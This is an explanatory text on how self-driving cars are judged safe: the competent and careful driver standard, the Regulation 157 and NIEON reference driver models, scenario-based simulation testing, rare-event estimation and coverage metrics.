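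Insurers and safety groups tended to favour the competent and careful driver as the standard, because they expected the public to demand more than average performance. This standard also helps identify failures that don't lead to accidents. If a car stays at a red light while a police officer waves traffic through, it causes no accident, at-fault or otherwise, and barely affects an average crash rate. Only a comparison with a competent and careful driver, who would have gone, shows that the car failed.

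Some respondents wanted a stricter bar than any of the three. Transport for London, which aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries on London's transport network by 2041, asked for vehicles safer than a competent and careful driver. It also wanted priority given to the safety of people outside cars, since London had 3,147 deaths and serious injuries among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in 2019, against 575 among car occupants. The research group Driverless Futures? cited early research in which a sizeable share of the public wanted self-driving cars to be at least a hundred times safer than conventional ones, much like trains and aircraft.

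The consultancy KPMG reported ethicists' argument that an algorithm's error can be magnified in a way that one person's error cannot. This is a good reason to worry about many vehicles failing in the same way on the same day, but a weaker reason to demand a lower crash rate, because the rate already includes every repetition of the error.

### How Britain chose

The Law Commissions concluded that the acceptable level of risk is a political question for ministers. In August 2022 the government proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard. According to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024), 56% of the 66 responses that officials could classify were positive, 39% were negative and 5% were neutral. None of the opponents thought the standard too strict. Some wanted a higher one, and others read the phrase as less demanding than the government did. The Automated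 Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers' safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which leaves room for a higher standard.

In June 2026, UK ministers proposed requiring no more than that minimum. They argue in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) that a higher standard would add to the international requirements and delay vehicles that could save lives. They also argue that nobody has defined such a standard in measurable terms. One respondent had warned that people might drive more aggressively around overcautious automated cars.

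The point about measurement also applies to careful and competent driving, since the same paper found no clear definition of it in the evidence. The Department for Transport commissioned public workshops on the phrase partly for that reason. Participants often found it ambiguous, accepted it more readily when they understood that it meant better than average, and described it through behaviour rather than crash statistics. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has a more concrete definition for the lane-keeping systems it assesses. Its competent and careful driver is as proficient as someone who qualifies for admission to the training programme for Dutch driving examiners, so an authority could find such people and watch them drive.

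### What the United Nations means by the phrase

The competent and careful driver is also the standard in UN Regulation No. 185, which treats it as a general concept. On 31 May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed an explanation of the concept for the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the vehicle regulations forum. Under the proposal, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, and take account of national differences. For example, a flash of the headlights often means "after you" in Britain and "get out of my way" in Italy.

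A fuller draft text for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver as a technology-neutral comparator and gives two example approaches. A manufacturer may compare its system with a reference driver, which is a model or data set that represents how a specified human would perform. Or it may list the behaviours expected of a competent and careful driver and show that its system exhibits them. It may also combine the two approaches, and the draft does not presume that either is better. A manufacturer that uses data from a population of drivers should select, process and interpret them appropriately.

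This freedom suits a rule that has to cover both a motorway lorry and a city robotaxi, but it also lets the manufacturer set much of the standard. Two companies could satisfy the same rule with quite different reference drivers, one slower to react than the other, and the approval authority would have to decide whether each choice was reasonable.

A system can be as safe as this driver in total without being as safe in each situation. Regulation No. 157, an older UN rule, uses total risk, as does the European definition of unreasonable risk, but the regulation compares the system with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. The Department for Transport described its version of the standard as a backstop that applies in every scenario, so a car could not make up for obstructing a police officer by driving excellently on dual carriageways.

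### The driver in Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), in force since January 2021, gives manufacturers an official precedent for using a reference driver. It covers automated lane keeping at speeds of up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An annex provides two mathematical driver models as guidance on what counts as preventable. Engineers simulate a dangerous event with the reference driver, and if it crashes, they class the event as unpreventable. According to the annex, automated systems can be expected to prevent some of these events anyway.

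The annex covers three kinds of event. Another vehicle may cut in from the next lane, the vehicle ahead may pull out and reveal a slower one, or the vehicle ahead may brake suddenly. In a cut-in, the first reference driver works like this:

1. Vehicles wander a little within their lanes, so the driver ignores a neighbour until its centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its own lane.
2. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
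3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking begins.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², and stays there. The driver brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below two seconds.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 m/s) when a car doing a steady 72 km/h (20 m/s) starts to move into its lane. The closing speed is 10 m/s. The gap shrinks in three stages:

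- while the driver perceives and reacts: 10 × (0.4 + 0.75) = 11.5 m
- while the braking builds up: 10 × 0.6 − (12.65 × 0.6³) / 6 = 5.5 m
- under full braking, until the speeds match: 7.72² / (2 × 7.59) = 3.9 m

The figure of 12.65 m/s³ is the jerk, the rate at which braking increases, and 7.72 m/s is the closing speed that remains after the build-up. The total is about 21 m. If the gap is larger than that when the other car leaves its wandering zone, the reference driver avoids it and the automated car must do so too. If the gap is 20 m, and the other car is fully across by the time they meet, the reference driver hits it at roughly 14 km/h and the event counts as unpreventable. (The annex allows slightly harder braking once the two vehicles fully overlap, which this sum leaves out.)

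The driver covers more than half of the 21 m before touching the brake, so the pass mark depends mainly on two timing values. Each tenth of a second added to them extends by a metre the distance within which the machine is not required to avoid a collision. The regulation gives no source for the values, although the Japanese car manufacturers' association has published some background.

The second reference driver, the fuzzy safety model, tries to add anticipation. It comes from the work behind *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a study in the European Commission's research repository. Fuzzy logic replaces a yes-or-no threshold with a degree of danger between 0 and 1, so this driver can slow gently for a mild threat. It first checks whether the other vehicle is ahead, slower, moving sideways towards it and likely to arrive in its path in time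 to matter. Then it compares the gap with two distances:

safe distance = vτ + v²/(2 × 4) − u²/(2 × 7) + 2

unsafe distance = vτ + v²/(2 × 6) − u²/(2 × 7)

Here v is the automated car's speed, u is the other car's speed and τ is a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. The formulas allow for the other car suddenly braking at 7 m/s². The gap is safe if the driver could then stop with comfortable braking of 4 m/s², and unsafe if even 6 m/s² would not be enough. At the speeds in the example, the safe and unsafe thresholds are 108 m and 69 m. The model adds a two-metre margin to each, so the driver does nothing when the gap exceeds about 110 m, brakes at 4 m/s² when it is below about 71 m, and brakes in proportion in between. A further measure, for imminent collisions, raises the braking towards 6 m/s² once the gap falls below 20 m.

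The two official drivers therefore behave very differently. If a car 80 m ahead, with 1.7 m of sideways clearance, drifts towards the automated car's lane at 20 cm a second, it will close the clearance in 8.5 seconds. The automated car needs about nine seconds to get past it, so the fuzzy driver's first check identifies a risk, and the formulas call for braking at about 3.1 m/s², a firm press of the pedal. Most people would probably wait to see whether the car kept drifting. Yet the same driver does not react to a car alongside that swerves into it, because the first check requires the other car's rear to be ahead of the automated car's front. Researchers still use this model, and *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes the rule in its specification.

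*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compared both reference drivers with people in real emergencies. The researchers took 38 near-crashes from a study that had recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers over two years. In each one, a slower car cut in abruptly and the volunteer avoided it by braking. The researchers reconstructed both vehicles' movements from video and radar, removed the volunteer's braking, and simulated each reference driver's response instead.

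The first reference driver generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three of the 38 events. The fuzzy driver generally braked much earlier than the volunteers, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues concluded that the first does not behave like a competent and careful driver and that the fuzzy driver seems overly careful.

The sample includes only events in which the volunteer avoided a crash, so it cannot show how often competent drivers crash in cut-ins. It also leaves out events in which the volunteer steered away, because neither model can steer. Nobody had checked that the volunteers were competent and careful. Still, these ordinary, undistracted drivers avoided three crashes that the official reference driver did not. If a benchmark performs worse than they did, an automated vehicle can meet it and still have some crashes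 that the vehicle ought to prevent.

The choice of reference driver can also change a test's result. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses four reference drivers to show that the influence of a scenario's parameters depends on the system being tested. Besides the two annex models, the study includes a driver model based on another clause of the regulation that brakes after only 0.35 seconds.

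### A driver whose eyes are always on the conflict

A fixed delay describes drivers' reactions poorly. Drivers respond faster when danger develops quickly, and brake harder when it is urgent. Olleja and colleagues suggest that future models should reflect urgency. It is also often unclear when to start measuring reaction time. In a laboratory, timing starts when a light comes on, but on a road, a car in the next lane may drift, straighten, then drift further, with no obvious moment at which the driver ought to have noticed.

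Researchers at Waymo, led by Johan Engström, proposed in 2022 that a driver's response time should be measured from the onset of surprise. A driver might expect a neighbouring car to stay in its lane. As evidence against this builds up, the driver comes to believe that the car is cutting in, and acts once the evidence is strong enough. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the response as a gradual build-up of surprising evidence that the driver needs to respond.

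Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi had earlier given a way to put a number on such surprise, by measuring how far an observation shifts a person's beliefs:

surprise = Σ P(h | x) × log₂ [P(h | x) / P(h)], summed over every h

Each h is a possible explanation, P(h) is its probability before the observation x, and P(h | x) is its probability afterwards. If a driver initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the neighbouring car is cutting in, a slight wobble that raises the chance to 2% produces only about 0.006 bits of surprise. If the car crosses the line and the chance jumps from 1% to 90%, the surprise is about 5.5 bits. A driver model that uses this measure can ignore the wobble without a fixed wandering zone.

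Waymo used the surprise-based account to build a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". For each type of conflict, the company defines the driver's initial expectation and the surprising alternative. Human annotators then mark when the surprising evidence begins and when it is complete. The time between these points is the ramp-up time, and a straight line fitted to human crashes and near-crashes predicts the response:

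response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

When someone steps out from behind a van, the ramp-up is short and the response is fast. Both take longer when a car creeps out of a side street. The annotators follow written guidelines but still have to decide what would have surprised an attentive driver, so the standard depends partly on human judgement.

| | Regulation 157, first model | Fuzzy safety model | NIEON |
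|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the response to a cut-in | The other car's centre is 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The measured danger rises above zero | Evidence starts to contradict what the driver expected |
| Time before braking | 1.15 s | 0.75 s | Depends on how fast the evidence builds |
| Hardest braking in a cut-in | 7.6 m/s², or 0.85 g at full overlap | 6 m/s² | 8.3 m/s² |
| Steering | None | None | Can swerve left or right while braking |

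Waymo first compared its system with NIEON in reconstructions of fatal crashes. It requested the records of all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who the client was. Excluding unsuitable vehicles and roads left 72 crashes. The researchers simulated Waymo's system in place of either the road user who started the conflict or the one who had to respond. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, an earlier study of these crashes by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, found that the system avoided every crash as the initiator and 82% as the responder.

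In 2022, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's system with NIEON in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They used the 16 cases in which the system, as responder, had entered a conflict and needed to brake or steer urgently. Waymo's system prevented 12 of the crashes and NIEON prevented 10. Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by an estimated 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%.

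A difference of two crashes in 16 is small enough to be chance, and one company supplied the driving software, the simulator and the reference driver. The researchers made some choices that worked against the system, however, such as assuming slow processing in every part of the software at once. NIEON starts with the position and speed that Waymo's system had when the conflict began, so part of the 84% comes from the system's earlier driving. The figure therefore doesn't estimate what would have happened if the people in Chandler had simply been sober and attentive.

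Waymo has since applied the method to a much wider set of simulated conflicts. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) makes NIEON the acceptance criterion for each group of scenarios. Waymo adjusts the difficulty by changing the intercept in the response-time formula. A smaller intercept makes the reference driver respond faster, which has much the same effect as choosing a better percentile of the human population. Waymo uses a smaller intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users than for conflicts with vehicles, so its system must match a faster-responding driver in those conflicts.

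The company that builds the vehicle chose the intercept, and in doing so decided how much risk is acceptable. British officials have noted that such an "ideal human driver" might count as careful and competent under some definitions. NIEON sets a higher standard than any real driver meets in one respect, because nobody watches the right part of the road all the time.

Later research at the company has tried to explain the driver's whole response with one theory instead of a separate timing formula and braking curve. The active inference model described in the previous section is the main example. An early version, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), discloses that patent applications may cover the techniques and that Waymo funded part of the work at Delft. Patents and company funding are common in engineering, but an authority that accepts a company's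 reference driver may need the right to inspect and rerun it.

### Before the conflict begins

All the models in the table describe how a driver brakes or steers in response to a threat. Good drivers spend most of their effort avoiding such threats in the first place. They slow down beside parked vans, leave room for a hesitant cyclist, and hang back when a driver ahead seems lost. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish this conflict avoidance from collision avoidance and say that NIEON measures only the latter.

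The separation matters because a reference driver who starts at the automated car's speed can't show that the speed was too high. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van 15 m ahead, and that NIEON would take one second to respond. At 30 km/h, it would stop in just under 14 m. At 50 km/h, it would travel almost that far before braking and would need about 27 m in all. An automated car that passed the van at 50 km/h would hit the child, but so would its reference driver. The car's response would therefore look no worse than the reference driver's, even though a competent and careful driver might have been doing 30 km/h.

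Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a well-known model that Mobileye's researchers published in 2017, does address the earlier stage. It is a set of formulas for the distances a vehicle should keep so that it does not cause a collision and can cope with some mistakes by others. It covers spacing well, but somebody must specify what other road users might plausibly do, which a driver judges by reading the scene. For example, the van may be an ice cream van, whose customers are more likely than most people to run into the road without looking.

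Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that simulated testing concentrates on avoiding collisions and has no comprehensive way to evaluate good driving. They propose combining behavioural competencies and pass criteria in one framework that authorities could use both in scenario tests and after deployment.

None of these reference drivers helps to judge how a vehicle should respond to the police officer at the junction. She is not on a collision course with anyone, so there is no conflict from which to measure a reaction time, and the formulas have no variable for a gesture or a uniform. Regulation 157 does cover situations of this general kind on motorways. It lists roadworks and approaching emergency or enforcement vehicles among the unplanned events that require a "transition demand", in which the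 system asks the person in the driving seat to take over. So even the regulation with the most exact model of a human driver relies on an actual person in such situations, which a robotaxi with an empty front seat cannot do.

### Learning the reference driver from traffic

Zhang, Wang and Shum (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles*, propose replacing hand-written reference drivers with a "driver foundation model", a large AI model trained on recordings of human driving. They object that existing models follow fixed rules, handle interactions of only one to three road users, and consider safety but neglect comfort, progress and energy use. A car that meets a safety benchmark by hesitating everywhere can itself become a hazard or hold up traffic.

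They use video from drones hovering over roads in residential areas, junctions, roundabouts, expressways and construction zones. By January 2026 they had extracted more than 7.5 million trajectories, each giving a road user's position, speed and direction over time. A drone films all the vehicles at once, without the blind spots of cameras mounted on a car.

The planned model would take in these trajectories along with each vehicle's type and size, the weather and a question in ordinary language. It would output a reference path for the situation and a distribution of human driving behaviour, so that a developer could see whether its car brakes harder than, say, 95% of human drivers would there. It would also highlight the features of the scene that most influenced the prediction, to explain why people drive as they do. The paper describes a design and a data set but reports no trained model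 or test results.

The proposal answers part of the criticism of the older models. Real traffic involves more than three road users, and a range of human responses is a more realistic benchmark than a single driver with a reaction time of 1.15 seconds. The proposal could also cover the time before a conflict, because the recordings show how fast people drive past parked vans when nobody runs out.

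But a distribution of what people do doesn't establish what a car should do. The drones record careful drivers, tired ones and people looking at their phones, and they all look the same from above. Zhang and colleagues refer to "human-optimal" and "expert" driving without explaining how they would identify the experts. If most drivers exceed the limit on a certain street, a car that obeys it will fall outside the normal range, and somebody will have to decide that the car is right. Whoever selects the training data is therefore implicitly choosing among the Law Commissions' three standards.

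Rare events are another difficulty, because any general collection of video will include very few junctions with an officer directing traffic and not many more emergencies. The paper suggests generating rare scenarios artificially. That can supply unusual situations, but a model would also generate the human responses, and nobody would have checked those against a real person's.

The recordings also lack much of what drivers respond to. The model is meant to identify cues such as a distant pedestrian's posture, but the trajectories it would be trained on contain no posture, gaze or gesture. It might learn that cars sometimes cross on red when someone is standing still in the junction, without learning that the person waved them through. Its explanations would also be doubtful because they rely on attention weights, the numbers that show how strongly a model draws on each part of its input.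 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed in 2019 that very different weights can produce the same prediction.

Before an authority could use such a model as a pass mark, somebody would have to validate it, at least by the method that Olleja and colleagues used on the Regulation 157 drivers. A small average error on ordinary traffic would not be enough, since the copied drivers in the crossing experiments stopped for a pedestrian who had already gone. If engineers train both the benchmark and the car on recordings of everyday driving, both may also misread an unusual scene in the same way, and the car would pass despite its mistake.

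## Testing in scenarios and simulation

A reference driver can serve as a pass mark only in situations described in enough detail to simulate, and scenario testing supplies those descriptions. Developers rely on scenario testing because serious failures are too rare to wait for on public roads, and because repeatable tests let them compare successive versions of the software.

### From operating conditions to a test

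In ISO 34502, ISO (2022), the international standards body, sets out a procedure for motorways and other limited-access roads:

1. The developer sets safety test objectives. An objective may be a maximum rate, such as no hazardous behaviour in a given number of test hours, or a comparison with a reference driver.
2. The developer works out which scenarios are relevant to the ODD.
3. Analysts search these for risk factors, meaning conditions that make harm likelier or more severe. A scenario with at least one risk factor is a "critical scenario".
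4. They derive test scenarios that cover the relevant range.
5. They choose concrete cases and assign each one to simulation, a test track or a public road.
6. Testers run the cases.
7. Evaluators combine the results into an overall finding on safety.

A companion standard on evaluating scenarios and generating test cases, BSI's *BS ISO 34505:2025* (2025) in its British edition, followed in June 2025.

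One way to generate scenarios is to combine the basic elements of the ODD. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) covers the standard's motorway scenarios. These combine three kinds of road (main carriageway, merge zone and departure zone), two actions by the automated car (keeping its lane or changing it) and four actions by another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating from behind or slowing down ahead), giving 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 scenarios. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) extends the method to ordinary roads, where junctions and turning vehicles bring the total to 58. There are separate scenarios for motorcycles, cyclists and pedestrians.

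Such a list contains every combination of its elements, but people choose the elements and may leave some out. Crash records can be used to check their choice, and the Japanese framework compares its list with German, American and Japanese crash data. These records show where human drivers fail, but a machine may fail in other situations. Recordings of ordinary driving provide the numbers, such as how closely and at what speed people cut in. Experts add cases they have met or can imagine, and a case such as an officer directing traffic would probably be added this way.

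Generated scenarios can easily miss that case. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), who work at the self-driving lorry company Torc Robotics, generate families of scenarios by crossing the features of an ODD with 21 driving behaviours. The urban behaviours include obeying traffic signals, giving way and negotiating junctions, but the list doesn't include following the directions of a person in the road. They describe the list as illustrative and incomplete, but a developer who used it unchanged would never generate a scenario that included the officer's wave.

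The next step is to turn a description into numbers. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) proposed three levels of detail that the industry still uses. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a slower car cuts in on a straight motorway". A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, such as 60 to 130 km/h for the automated car's speed and 5 to 60 m for the gap. A concrete scenario fixes every value, for example at 108 km/h and 20 m. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) adds the abstract scenario, a level between functional and logical. It states conditions that must hold ("a car crosses our path while we turn") without scripting every movement, which suits city streets better.

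Writing scenarios this precisely exposes mistakes. Reimann and colleagues wrote the 24 motorway scenarios as logical formulas so that software could find them in recordings. In early trials, most of the formulas were true for some recordings only because the vehicles were already dangerously close at the start, so they had to add a condition that the scene begins safely. They also proposed an extension to the standard's descriptions.

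Simulation gives testers the most control and suits most cases. A track provides real tyres, sensors and weather, but testers can run only a few cases a day there, with dummies in place of people. Public roads have real people, but testers have almost no control there and cannot make a particular event happen.

Each case then needs a pass criterion. For a cut-in, it may be that the car avoids any collision a reference driver would avoid. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe two ways to get this wrong. In a false rejection, the car fails a test that no driving system could have passed with those brakes. They find this common among methods that search for extreme situations. In a false acceptance, the car passes a test that is too easy to show whether it drives safely. If a car can pass a green light without changing speed, its success doesn't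 show whether it noticed the light, so a good test requires the car to change what it is doing.

Two exclusions from scenario testing matter for judgement. ISO 34502 analyses the traffic and largely ignores the particular system, so its scenarios work for any manufacturer's car, but it leaves the limits of a machine-learning classifier to other standards. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association excludes anticipation from uniform testing. In its example, the load on a lorry ahead looks likely to fall. A competent and careful driver would already have dropped back, but the association leaves the response to competition between manufacturers because nobody can yet say whether a collision will occur.

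### Too many cases to run

A logical scenario with ten parameters, each with ten possible values, contains 10¹⁰ concrete scenarios. Running them one after another at one second each would take about 317 years. A thousand computers could finish in about four months, but two more parameters with ten values each would raise that to more than 30 years. The developer would have to repeat this for every other logical scenario, and arguably again after each software update.

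Ten values per parameter is also a coarse grid. Ten gaps spread evenly from 5 to 60 m are about 6 m apart, but in the worked example for Regulation 157, a difference of about a metre separated a near miss from a collision. Weather adds more parameters. To simulate rain, an engineer has to represent it as weaker sensor signals and less grip. Under the Japanese framework, a car is expected to avoid collisions even when disturbances like these coincide with dangerous traffic.

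### The officer as a scenario

In one functional scenario, a car approaches a red light at a junction and a police officer waves it through. The officer's signal has to contradict the light, because if the light were green, a car that ignored the officer would still pass the test, which would be a false acceptance. This scenario is easy to describe in words but harder to turn into a logical scenario.

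| Feature | How a tester could write it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's position | Metres from the stop line and from the centre of the lane | Very little |
| Start of the wave | Seconds before the car reaches the stop line | Very little |
| Light and weather | Brightness, rainfall, angle of the sun | Whether the simulated cameras respond as real ones do |
| Clothing | A choice from a list of uniforms | Whether a driver would accept an outfit that is not on the list |
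| The gesture | Joint angles over time, recorded from an actor | What the movement means: the same sweep of the arm can mean "go" or "hurry up" |
| The person addressed | The direction of the head and chest | Whom she means when the car and a bus are in line |
| The cross traffic | The moment each car brakes | Whether its driver has understood her and will stay stopped |

The upper rows are ordinary parameters that a computer can vary automatically. The lower rows can also hold numbers, but those numbers describe a body or a vehicle, while the driver has to infer what somebody intends. A tester could therefore run a million versions of the scene, each with the officer in a different position, and still learn only how the car responds to one actor's wave.

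Writing the traffic law as a formula doesn't remove this difficulty. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ROMAN*, use a formula for the Chinese rule on turning right at a red light. If the light is red, the car is turning right, it has reached the stop line, and no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is in front, it must eventually move off. A rule for the officer could have the same form:

light is red AND officer directs this car to proceed AND path is clear → car eventually moves off

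The simulator can evaluate the condition "officer directs this car to proceed" because the tester set it to true when writing the scenario. The car has to infer it from the officer's gesture, so a pass shows only that the car's interpretation matched the tester's. That is a reasonable standard when the officer waves clearly, but much less so when the officer only half-raises an arm.

For unclear gestures, a tester could change what counts as a pass. The car might have to slow down, stay out of the path of anything moving, and either work out what the gesture means or call for remote assistance within a set time. To decide which gestures are unclear, the tester could show each clip to 50 competent drivers. If 48 of them would go, the gesture is clear and the car should go. If only 27 would, it is unclear and the test should reward caution. This is slow and expensive compared with generating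 another million positions, but it would bring human judgement into the test in a form that an authority could inspect.

### Searching for rare failures

Developers can't test every scenario, so they search for the ones that matter. Some searches aim only to find failures. LawBreaker, an earlier tool that Chi and colleagues use for comparison, changes scenarios at random, keeps those that bring the car closest to breaking a traffic law, and changes them again. This produces a list of weaknesses but doesn't show how often they would occur on the road.

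Importance sampling can estimate the rate as well. The tester deliberately generates too many dangerous cases, then gives each one less weight in the average to correct for this. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes the weight as a likelihood ratio. With n simulated cases x₁ to xₙ, the estimated probability of a crash is

P = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ), summed over all n cases

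where I(xᵢ) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't, p(xᵢ) is the probability of the case in real traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test.

Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is very tight, and the automated car crashes in a tenth of those and in no others. The true crash rate is one in 100,000 cut-ins. If the tester makes half of all simulated cut-ins tight, each tight one has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A thousand runs should produce about 50 crashes, giving an estimate of 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need five million runs to produce about 50 crashes.

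The method works only if q includes every kind of failure. If the tester's scenarios never include an officer, the estimate omits every crash that involves one. Choosing q also gets harder as scenarios become more complicated, because a car may fail in several unrelated ways. According to *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, earlier studies dealt with lane changes and car-following, and some combined several distributions to cover each dangerous region. An adaptive version of the method improves q as results come in, and *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extended it to sequences of decisions.

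Sequences are a particular problem because a drive consists of thousands of small decisions by other road users, nearly all of them uneventful. A learning system trained to find the few dangerous ones gets almost no useful feedback. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues removed the moments without danger from the training data and joined up the rest, so the system learned only from moments that affected safety. The simulated vehicles around the test car drove normally most of the time. At critical moments, the trained network set the probability that they would do something hostile, such as cutting in, and importance weights corrected the final crash rate for this added hostility.

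The researchers tried this with a real automated car on a motorway track and an urban track, feeding simulated traffic into its software as it drove. They reported that evaluation was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than in ordinary simulated traffic, so a crash rate that would have taken years to measure might now take hours. The measured rate still applied only to traffic that behaved like the recordings the team had used to build its model.

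Later work has mostly widened the range of scenarios. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learned methods can expose failures. The generator in *ROMAN* learns how vehicles, signals and pedestrians interact, and concentrates on serious violations, using a large language model to rate the severity and frequency of each. Chi and colleagues tested Baidu's Apollo driving software in the CARLA simulator and produced violations of all 81 clauses of Chinese traffic law that they had written as formulas. On one type of junction, one earlier tool had missed three clauses and another had missed eight. Engineers can use the violations to find faults, but the totals are weak evidence of how safe the software is on the road, because the generator was designed to produce violations.

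Learned world models generate the data a car's sensors would receive. Wayve, a British self-driving company, presented GAIA-2 in 2025. It generates matching video for several cameras, and engineers can set the weather, the road layout and the positions of other vehicles. In February 2026, Waymo announced a model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that generates both camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Developers can use such models to create scenes that no fleet has recorded, such as an officer in an unfamiliar uniform in the snow.

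Generated scenes are useful for finding perception errors. But their probability in real traffic can't be estimated reliably, so p in the formula is unknown and the failures can't be combined into a failure rate. The meaning of a generated gesture is also uncertain. An engineer who requests a scene of an officer waving a car through may get an arm movement that real drivers would read as "stop". Software that scores the test by the wording of the request would then mark the car wrong for stopping.

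### What a coverage figure counts

A developer who cannot run every case still has to argue that the chosen ones are enough, and often does so with a coverage percentage. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, define several. One counts tags, which are labels for relevant features, such as a lorry being present or a vehicle on the left:

coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories), summed over every tag L and scenario category C

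N(L, C) is the number of recorded scenarios in category C with tag L, and n is the number the tester wants of each combination. Because of the minimum, a thousand examples of one combination cannot make up for having none of another.

The researchers applied this to drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways, with ten categories and 18 tags. Every combination occurred at least ten times, so coverage for n = 10 was 100%. None of the 18 tags concerned a person directing traffic. Adding one would presumably have lowered the figure, even with the same recordings.

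Another of their measures is the share of recorded time that falls within any scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, no nearby vehicle was doing anything on the list, or there was no other vehicle at all. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would bring the figure to 100%. This measure is more informative than counting tags because it revealed a gap in the researchers' list. It still can't reveal a misunderstood event. If a car creeps through a red light because an officer has waved, the database might tag it as "leading vehicle accelerating" and record the moment as covered.

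More data helps testers find rare scenarios. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes European projects that let testers search several scenario databases through one interface, partly to increase coverage. However, databases that use the same list of categories will all miss any category the list omits.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, point out that tags cannot detect types of scenario that nobody has defined. They group recordings automatically instead, then estimate how much data would be needed to find a new group. The calculation resembles collecting a set of picture cards. If an unknown type makes up a fraction p of all scenarios, the chance of meeting it at least once in N independent scenarios is

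1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A tester needs about 30,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a type that makes up one scenario in 10,000. For a type that makes up one in a million, the tester needs about three million. The tester has to assume this frequency, but nobody knows how often an unknown type of event occurs. The method can still support a claim that no common type is missing. The result also depends on how scenarios are grouped, because finer categories need more data before a tester can call them complete.

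Even with a complete set of categories, testers would still need to know what passing one test proves about similar tests. According to Li and colleagues, most coverage claims assume that a car that passes a hard test will pass easier versions of it, and that a car that completes a manoeuvre from one starting point would also complete it from any later point along the way. Most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested did not behave this way. A car may stop for a pedestrian at 50 km/h and hit the same pedestrian at 40. If so, testing every tenth value is a poor guide to the values in between, and a high coverage figure gives less assurance than it would for simpler machines.

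ISO 21448 deals with incomplete specifications, so it requires developers to address unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones. It recommends exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet testing. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce the distance that developers must drive and concludes that no alternative can fully replace road testing. Continental, a supplier that would benefit from less road testing, funded the research.

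### Whether to believe the simulator

A pass in simulation is evidence about the real car only if the simulator is accurate enough for that test. Engineers usually check the simulator's parts first, comparing simulated braking with track measurements, and simulated radar or camera signals with recordings of the same object in similar weather. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association sets requirements for each kind of sensor because sensors fail in different ways. Lidar may register raindrops as objects, and low sun can blind a camera.

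Testers then check the whole system by driving a concrete scenario several times on a track and rebuilding it in the simulator with the measured starting conditions. They compare when the car braked in the two, how its speed changed and how close it came to the obstacle. They can also feed recorded sensor data from public roads into the software and see whether it makes the same decision as it did on the road.

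The size of the simulator's error matters more than whether simulated and track results look alike. Suppose a simulated car stops 60 cm from a dummy, and in 20 track runs the real car stops up to 50 cm closer than predicted. Even with the largest of those errors, the real car would stop 10 cm from the dummy. If the simulated car had stopped 40 cm away, the same error would mean a collision, so the simulated result would not be evidence that the real car stops in time.

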